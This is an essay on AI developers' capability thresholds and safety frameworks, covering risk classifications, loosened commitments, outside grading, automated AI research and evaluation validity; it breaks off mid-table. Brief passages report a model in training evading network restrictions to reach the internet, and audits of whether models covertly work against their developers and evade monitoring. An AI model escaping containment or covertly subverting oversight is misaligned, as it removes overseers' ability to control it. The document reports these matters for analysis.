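OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry when it launched in July 2025. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. It trained the system to refuse risky requests and used automatic monitors to look for dangerous biological content.

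In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI did this as a precaution, since it lacked definitive evidence that the model could carry out a whole attack by itself. The company added monitoring and created a trusted-access programme for people who wanted to use the model's more advanced abilities for defence.

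On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the previous night. Constantin reported 11 days later that OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20% extra computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that further evidence had convinced the company that Astra met the Critical threshold.

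The requirement for safeguards during development proved important in July, when the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test inside OpenAI. Restrictions that began only at release would not have prevented it. But OpenAI had not decided in advance what it would do about a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, had already criticised the framework for leaving this unsettled.

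Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, at CB-1. The classification changed little, because Anthropic had introduced the protections for that level with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but it was a reason to continue them. These protections include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. Under its current policy, Anthropic plans to keep them or replace them with others at least as strong.

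OpenAI did not need to decide whether Astra was AGI before restricting its cyber abilities. The company classified Astra as Critical two days before Brockman welcomed the "AGI era", and the classification would have been equally justified if he had said that era had not begun.

However, an accident or a chief executive's judgement can also lead a company to slow down, and some of the most disruptive decisions of 2026 didn't come from a capability threshold. On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, according to the company, no incident prompted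 the delay.

### A proposed threshold for "model IQ"

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed something closer to a general threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman, Brockman and the company called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggested perplexity and other evaluations as the most promising basis for capability thresholds, and described perplexity as their closest approximation of model IQ.

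Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* words and the model gives each actual next word a probability *pᵢ*, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved and gave each one a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would fall to 4. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.)

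Perplexity is much easier to measure than AGI, but it depends on which texts the testers choose. Like other overall scores, it could miss the effects of intensive training in one dangerous field. It also isn't a direct measure of how much smarter a model is than a person, because language models overtook people at predicting text years ago.

OpenAI wants the first such threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. That requirement addresses a specific danger, and perplexity would only indicate when to check for it. Even so, OpenAI is now considering a single scale, although its existing thresholds separate biology from cyberattack. Ethics scholars who thought developers had abandoned the idea of machine IQ would have reason to object.

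### Companies revise their own rules

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. In a review of the first year, which is still on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and had not designed the tests in one field to provide the sixfold safety margin.

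The second version, in October 2024, extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the margin with more general requirements. Anthropic explained that rushing tests made them worse and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. These explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses. But a commitment that a company can relax after finding it hard to follow is different from one that an outsider enforces.

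In May 2025, days before it introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic decided that those protections would not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research.

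Anthropic may be right about what would happen if it paused alone, but every company can use the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that if companies measure their risk against competitors' risk, all of their standards could weaken together.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automating AI research. A model that reached CB-2 would need stronger protections, but reaching CB-2 alone wouldn't trigger the promise. In other cases, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

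Anthropic also revised the research threshold in April and July 2026. In November, the company determined that it had met the threshold. But Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the decision concerned expected future models, and that Anthropic didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold.

Critics dispute how much harm the changes have done. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the loss of unilateral commitments among his complaints about Anthropic. Amodei replied with a list of costly precautions, including very aggressive filtering of biological requests and delaying the company's Mythos model. Both lists can be accurate, because a company may take expensive precautions now while promising less about future ones, which could be more expensive.

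OpenAI loosened its rules as well. Its first framework had four levels of risk, and the company said it would not release a model above "medium". Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version allowed the company to release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under that last provision, OpenAI's decision depends partly on what the least careful company able to build such a model chooses to release.

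### How outsiders grade the frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation SaferAI, published the most detailed independent grading of these policies. They assessed 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and supported each judgement with quotations and reasoning. The criteria are adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

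| Area | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column is the most useful part of the grading because it shows that a company scoring 18% could triple its score using only commitments that other AI companies have already made. The low score therefore can't be explained just by nuclear engineers having had decades to develop their methods. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow methods from other industries without waiting for new research. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk.

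Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions such as pausing. An outsider can't easily show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. The researchers conclude that the frameworks currently work better for companies' own planning than for holding them accountable.

The grades measure whether a document contains a commitment rather than whether the company keeps it, so a careful company with a short policy could score badly. Grading also required judgement, and one of the graders, Siméon Campos, had led the work that the standard came from. Anthropic's 34% predates the version of its policy that dropped its pledge to pause.

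Outsiders are gaining more access to developers' models, but mostly for purposes other than checking capability classifications. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations study its models and internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will examine, for example, whether models covertly work against their developers and whether monitoring would catch them. The article describes no assignment to check OpenAI's biological or cyber classifications.

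Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate, with board approval in some cases. The company requires a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out significant information, although its oversight trust can request one at other times. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

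### Harms the frameworks leave out

OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if it meets all five of the company's criteria, according to The Decoder. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A hiring system that rejected qualified disabled applicants for ten years might do enormous harm and still fail the last criterion, because the harm would be gradual and someone could in theory notice and correct it.

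OpenAI used its criteria to remove persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would address the risk through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this explanation unconvincing. The earlier framework's Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. It is hard to see why that ability would be less dangerous than the ones OpenAI kept. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

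Anthropic says it wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Its usage rules and research on social effects cover other concerns. A focused policy helps because staff who must check for every possible harm may not check properly for any of them. But harms outside the framework have no threshold or planned response, so the company can more easily put off dealing with them.

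A November 2024 draft of Raman and colleagues' recommendations set capability thresholds only for malicious uses. After workshops with companies, academics and civil society groups, they added discrimination, economic disruption and other harms that build up as organisations adopt AI. They thought these harms were the most probable, and warned that a narrow focus on advanced abilities could distract from dangers in systems already in use.

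Safety frameworks also largely neglect dangers that nobody has predicted. Ethics scholars and people who fear catastrophe largely agree that companies should look for these dangers, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to do so. Open-ended testing, in which experts try to discover harmful uses without a list of what to look for, would help. A company could do it without deciding whether its model was generally intelligent or waiting for the model to reach any of its existing thresholds.

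## Automation of AI research as the decisive threshold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set a threshold for automated AI research, although research isn't itself a harm like a cyberattack or an epidemic. They watch for it because AI that improves AI could turn today's systems into much stronger ones, perhaps faster than anyone could test the new systems for other dangers. Many people who have stopped talking about AGI now base most of their argument on this ability, which seems much narrower than general intelligence.

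### From today's systems to much stronger ones

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's research effort is growing by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people, because developers keep adding computing power and getting more out of each unit of it.

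Suppose that people do 100 units of research a year and AI does one, and that human research grows by 5% a year while AI research grows tenfold. The total rises from 101 units to 115 after one year, 210 after two and about 1,116 after three. AI makes little difference at first, but after three years it does about nine-tenths of the work. This assumes that a unit of AI work can replace a unit of human work. If AI can do only some of the jobs in a laboratory, adding more AI does not get the other jobs done.

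AI research looks like one of the easier kinds of research to automate, because it happens mostly on computers and a program can score many of the results. A system that found better ways to train models wouldn't need to know any medicine or law, which is why Drexler thought this route to an intelligence explosion did not depend on AGI.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) warns against planning for this threshold alone. It describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI changes little until a breakthrough rapidly produces extremely advanced systems. But AI might first transform the economy, or change how people find information and make decisions. Those changes could affect who is in power when automated AI research takes off, and how good their tools are for dealing with it. Automated research could still be the greatest danger, but its outcome would depend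 partly on the earlier changes.

### Help, automation and acceleration

People use "recursive self-improvement" for several different things:

- help with research: people decide what to do, and AI does parts of it, such as writing code
- automated coding: AI does all the programming; the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "automated coder" for an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff
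- full automation: AI does all the research, including deciding what to study
- self-sustaining acceleration: AI improves faster and faster even if nobody adds researchers, training compute or other outside inputs.

A company with an automated coder could still be short of good ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even fully automating AI research may not accelerate progress if improvements become harder to find. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines.

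Acceleration could also begin before full automation, if each new model made the same staff sufficiently more productive. METR raised this possibility in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation, and that the staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk.

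### When automated research speeds up

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software, so that doubling *A* halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Let *R* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is

$$g = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where *k* is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises growth by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate unless effort increases.

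While people do the research, effort depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, better software provides more or better researchers on the same computers. If effort is then proportional to *A*, the equation becomes

$$g = k'A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where *k′* is another constant. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

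| Doubling of *A* | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 34 | 60 | 135 |

When β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this result. The equation must stop being accurate before then, because nothing real becomes infinite. When β is 1.5, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Automation might speed up progress at first by giving the company many more researchers, but the speedup would fade.

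Nobody outside the companies knows λ and β, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If *A* grows at a steady rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling each year, which puts the ratio at 1, on the boundary. They also list other estimates of software progress, including 2.5 and 10 times a year, which would put the ratio at about 0.8 or 2.1. The historical evidence therefore doesn't settle whether progress in a fully automated laboratory would speed up or slow down.

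Cunningham and colleagues use a different test for today's partly automated laboratories. If the ratio is 1, tripling *A* must triple research effort to sustain the same growth rate without outside help. Tripling *A* adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

They estimate that each point has recently added at most about 9% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, the evidence didn't clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, seven points multiply research effort by about 1.9 rather than 3, so the feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration.

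Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would strengthen their conclusion for that period. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points may have added more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in the autumn, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort also doubled and fewer than about 4.5 index points separated the two models, the feedback would have passed the threshold. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them in quick Slack polls and a gain for each person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

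*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. If a company needs three months to train and test a model, the model can't help design its successor until those three months are over. A fixed delay rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but each new model could still bring a larger gain than the last.

### The slowest step

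An imaginary research project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on programming and 20 on choosing ideas and checking results. If AI does the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so the whole can go at most five times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, the overall speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

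Amdahl's law says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began writing most of the company's code and people couldn't review it fast enough.

Even a fivefold speedup would fit five years of progress into one. A company can also change the steps, for example by letting AI review some of the code. In a personal opinion article, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much research had sped up at Anthropic from the eightfold increase in the code it merged per day since 2021–2024. Every model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which may not be true. Some of his colleagues disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no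 second person did.

Fully automated AI research would no longer have to wait for people, but it would still have to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A million automated researchers might have to share the chips that a few thousand people use now. They could choose better experiments, but attempts to estimate how far good ideas can replace computing power have been inconclusive.

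Computing power also matters because some improvements work only in very large training runs. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI whose capability is

$$C = \min(A,T) \times T$$

where *T* is the computing power used in training. If *T* is 10, better software raises capability until *A* reaches 10 and capability reaches 100. After that, capability stays at 100 however good the software becomes, until the company gets more chips. The company might buy them with revenue from better AI, but this feedback is slower.

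AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Software that already achieves half of the highest possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Progress could then come in spurts, each ending when a part that AI can't improve becomes the constraint. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that feedback in general doesn't by itself determine how fast something will grow.

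METR found no evidence that shortages of ideas, chips or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But Infobae notes that METR wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

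### Research thresholds in the safety frameworks

The developers' thresholds refer to different stages of automation.

| Threshold | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row |
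| Anthropic | AI fully automates research or dramatically accelerates it, which the company interprets as a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

A threshold based on speed avoids the question of what counts as research ability, but it can arrive very late. If OpenAI confirmed that it had met the speed test after three months at five times the 2024 pace, it would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. Amdahl's law also suggests that the test is demanding, because a company could approach but never exceed a fivefold speedup if a fifth of the work still went at human speed.

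A company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people, so someone has to judge how much of the speedup is due to AI. This mattered when Anthropic applied its own threshold in 2026. According to thezvi, the company's system card for Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 times was higher because it included unreleased models, and METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

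METR also estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the additional 0.9, AI alone multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7, slightly less than a doubling. But both figures are so uncertain that AI's contribution could easily be on either side of the threshold.

Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold, but that decision did not apply to its new Mythos 5.2 model. thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic couldn't confidently say this model did not meet the threshold, given the estimates METR had published days earlier. Cotra, whose colleagues at METR wrote the report, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

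As in the dispute over whether Astra is AGI, people with similar evidence reached different conclusions. But here they were arguing about the same quantity and roughly the same number. Anthropic could avoid much of the disagreement by saying in advance whether it will act on the central estimate or on the top of the range.

### What happens inside the companies

Most figures for automated research come from AI companies themselves. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where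 AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic calculated the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come from rating errors alone, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic is a quarter of the way to full automation. If the index measured working time, doing that 26% instantly while everything else stayed the same would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work might also be the hardest to automate.

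In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this from its own measurements, and people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. So even by the company's account, the system helped with research but did not fully automate it.

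Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two cases can't show how often agents fail, and newer models may do better, but the work shows why automated coding and automated research need separate thresholds.

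Experiments with programmers show that even simpler kinds of help from AI are hard to measure. In early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI for each task, and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for programmers who returned for a second study, and by 4% for new recruits. Neither result ruled out a small slowdown. The true benefit could be much larger, because the second study tended to leave out the programmers and tasks that AI helped most.

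Surveys give higher figures. METR (2026) reported in May that technical workers typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Speed can rise much more than value if AI speeds up work that few people need. METR had found in its early experiment that programmers' own estimates were unreliable.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which drew partly on interviews with staff, is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up a whole company's progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also found that people still directed the work and mainly used AI as an assistant. In May, Todd had written in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. METR's assessment makes the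 second claim harder to believe, at least for Anthropic.

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It criticised Anthropic, saying the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would have shown other companies how to speed up.

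METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look larger than it is. A doubling also doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself, because Anthropic was still adding chips, and AI could double the pace of research once without continuing to accelerate it.

Naam is more sceptical. In September he asked where the intelligence explosion was, because he thought results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. In the company's figures for March to October, success rates roughly doubled on tasks of two to four hours, although the two sets of results may not cover the same tasks. His objection about reliability is stronger. If agents reach 80% success only on OpenAI tasks of about 16 minutes, people have to spend a lot of time finding and correcting mistakes in longer ones, and that work becomes the slowest step.

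Another September 2026 paper, by 22 researchers, considered the possibility of an intelligence explosion and reported tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. These forecasts assume that trends will continue for project lengths that tests have barely covered, and even if AI can complete separate projects, people might still decide which ones to do. But if the extrapolations are right, companies have less than two years to decide what they will do when AI can run such projects.

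### Whether AI research needs general intelligence

AI can speed up research without being general. Cunningham and colleagues report that models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on AI optimisation problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. A system that only made training software more efficient could help its developer build a better version of it, and its lack of other abilities wouldn't matter at first.

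Later, any necessary step that people still do would probably matter, because it limits the overall speed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic imagines a future in which people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, even the smaller figure would require people to spend at most 1% of the time they now spend on each project. They would have to leave most of the results unchecked or let AI check them.

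Doing every step of AI research requires much more than programming. A researcher has to guess which of a hundred ideas is worth testing, and tell a discovery from a bug. They may have to abandon a plan after two months and learn a branch of mathematics they didn't expect to need. METR's definition of AGI includes months-long projects, and Chollet's requires efficient learning, so an AI that could do all of this work would have much of what both definitions require. The Indian Express describes recursive self-improvement as a key indicator of AGI.

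Still, developers may be able to train judgement about AI research without making a system good at everything. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half of the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own models, and deciding what to do next in a project is probably easier than deciding which project deserves a year of work. But the result is evidence against the view that only a general mind could have research judgement.

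Even an AI that could do all AI research might not be AGI. Unlike Clerk, the imagined office system, it could be good at long projects but not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI because it couldn't do most paid work. It could try to train another system to do that work, though. The threshold is therefore narrower than AGI if judged by what the system itself can do, but possibly almost as broad if judged by what it can build.

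People who warn about automated research don't need to assume AGI to argue that AI could speed up its own development. They need to assume more generality to argue that the acceleration would continue after people became the slowest part of the process, though only across the tasks involved in AI research. The abilities those tasks require are a large part of what people usually mean by general intelligence.

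### Whether the gains would spread

An AI that gets better at AI research won't necessarily get better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate by themselves, because only they feed back into research.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each software improvement raises them. Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback in AI research by the percentage increase in new improvements when *A* rises by 1%, and an increase above 1% means acceleration. For broad capabilities, they add the percentage change in how strongly those capabilities respond to *A* and apply the same test.

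For example, suppose new improvements rise by 1.2% when *A* rises by 1%, but the response of broad capabilities weakens by 0.3%. The net effect on broad capabilities is 0.9%, so AI research accelerates while progress in broad capabilities slows. This could happen if developers had plenty of programming problems whose answers can be checked automatically but little data on running a hospital.

Some gains would probably spread to other kinds of work. Developers use similar methods to train models for many tasks, and narrow research might produce an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help almost everywhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to be very uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

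How much a narrow acceleration of AI research matters depends on the danger. It could make cyberattacks more dangerous fairly directly, because they are also software work, but it would be weaker evidence that AI could help someone grow a virus. An argument that AI will surpass people at nearly everything needs a further premise, that gains in AI research carry over to work that is hard to check automatically. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup can't confirm that premise, because the index behind it mostly measures tasks that are easy to check.

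## Can tests show that a threshold has been crossed?

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a model has reached it. Gebru and Torres argued that nobody can properly test a system with no defined use. Developers who set thresholds keep the general system but test it for one named ability at a time. This works well when a model passes a test that closely resembles the dangerous task, but much less well when the model fails or the test is only a distant substitute for the real task. Some researchers who fear catastrophe think it can't work at all for the most capable AI agents.

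### What a test score stands for

Researchers cannot measure reasoning directly, the way a ruler measures height, so they write questions that seem to need reasoning and count the right answers. Such a test has construct validity if its score measures reasoning.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, applied the idea to tests meant to measure general abilities. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. One room holds carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They thought researchers had put together benchmarks such as ImageNet, for recognising objects in pictures, and GLUE, for understanding English, in much the same way, using whatever tasks were convenient. Others then treated the scores as progress in vision or language as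 a whole.

Bender and Hanna, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, later wrote *The Myth of AGI*, but the paper itself leaves AGI aside. It explains that AI researchers first adopted shared tests for practical jobs such as speech recognition, where they only had to ask whether the test reflected the job. A threshold for finding software flaws is closer to that use than a test of "understanding" is. The paper therefore supports testing specific abilities, as long as the test matches the ability.

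Many tests don't show whether a threshold has been crossed. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers, selected from leading conferences, that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

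One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well the model will do with larger numbers. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, not developers' private tests for dangerous abilities, and two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately. But developers also rely on public benchmarks, and outsiders being unable to criticise a private test doesn't show that it's valid.

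*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and the pattern should distinguish that ability from others. The second check is hard for tests of language models to pass, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. If a virology test and a programming test rank ten models in the same order, the ranking can't show that the virology test measures knowledge of viruses.

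Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several substitutes for tasks that are too dangerous to test directly. Testers can give a model a multiple-choice test, have a person mark its longer answers, or let it attempt some of the necessary work. They can also measure uplift, which is how much the model helps people with a difficult task. Most biological thresholds concern uplift.

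### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

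Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each had come from. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it.

AI helped much less than the written tests alone would have led people to expect. The models were already beating experts at questions about planning and correcting experiments, but experts usually write those questions, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. On the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching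 someone do them.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after the first, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got through. Hong and colleagues later combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

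So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completion.

The trial is good evidence that these models were below a threshold that requires AI to make a novice five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but it can't show whether they were below one that requires a doubling. OpenAI's threshold refers to "meaningful" help and Anthropic's to "significant" help, and neither gives a number, so the companies would still have to judge whether the result of even a much larger trial met their thresholds.

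Real attackers would face difficulties that the participants didn't, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They might also use AI more skilfully, since 40% of the participants who had AI never showed it a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models are now well over a year old, so the trial is much better evidence of a gap between written tests and practical help than of its current size.

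### The model and its surroundings

A test result also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software, which carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. It scored 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter", which kept Astra's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations.

ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each move.

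| Reasoning setting | Standard software | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
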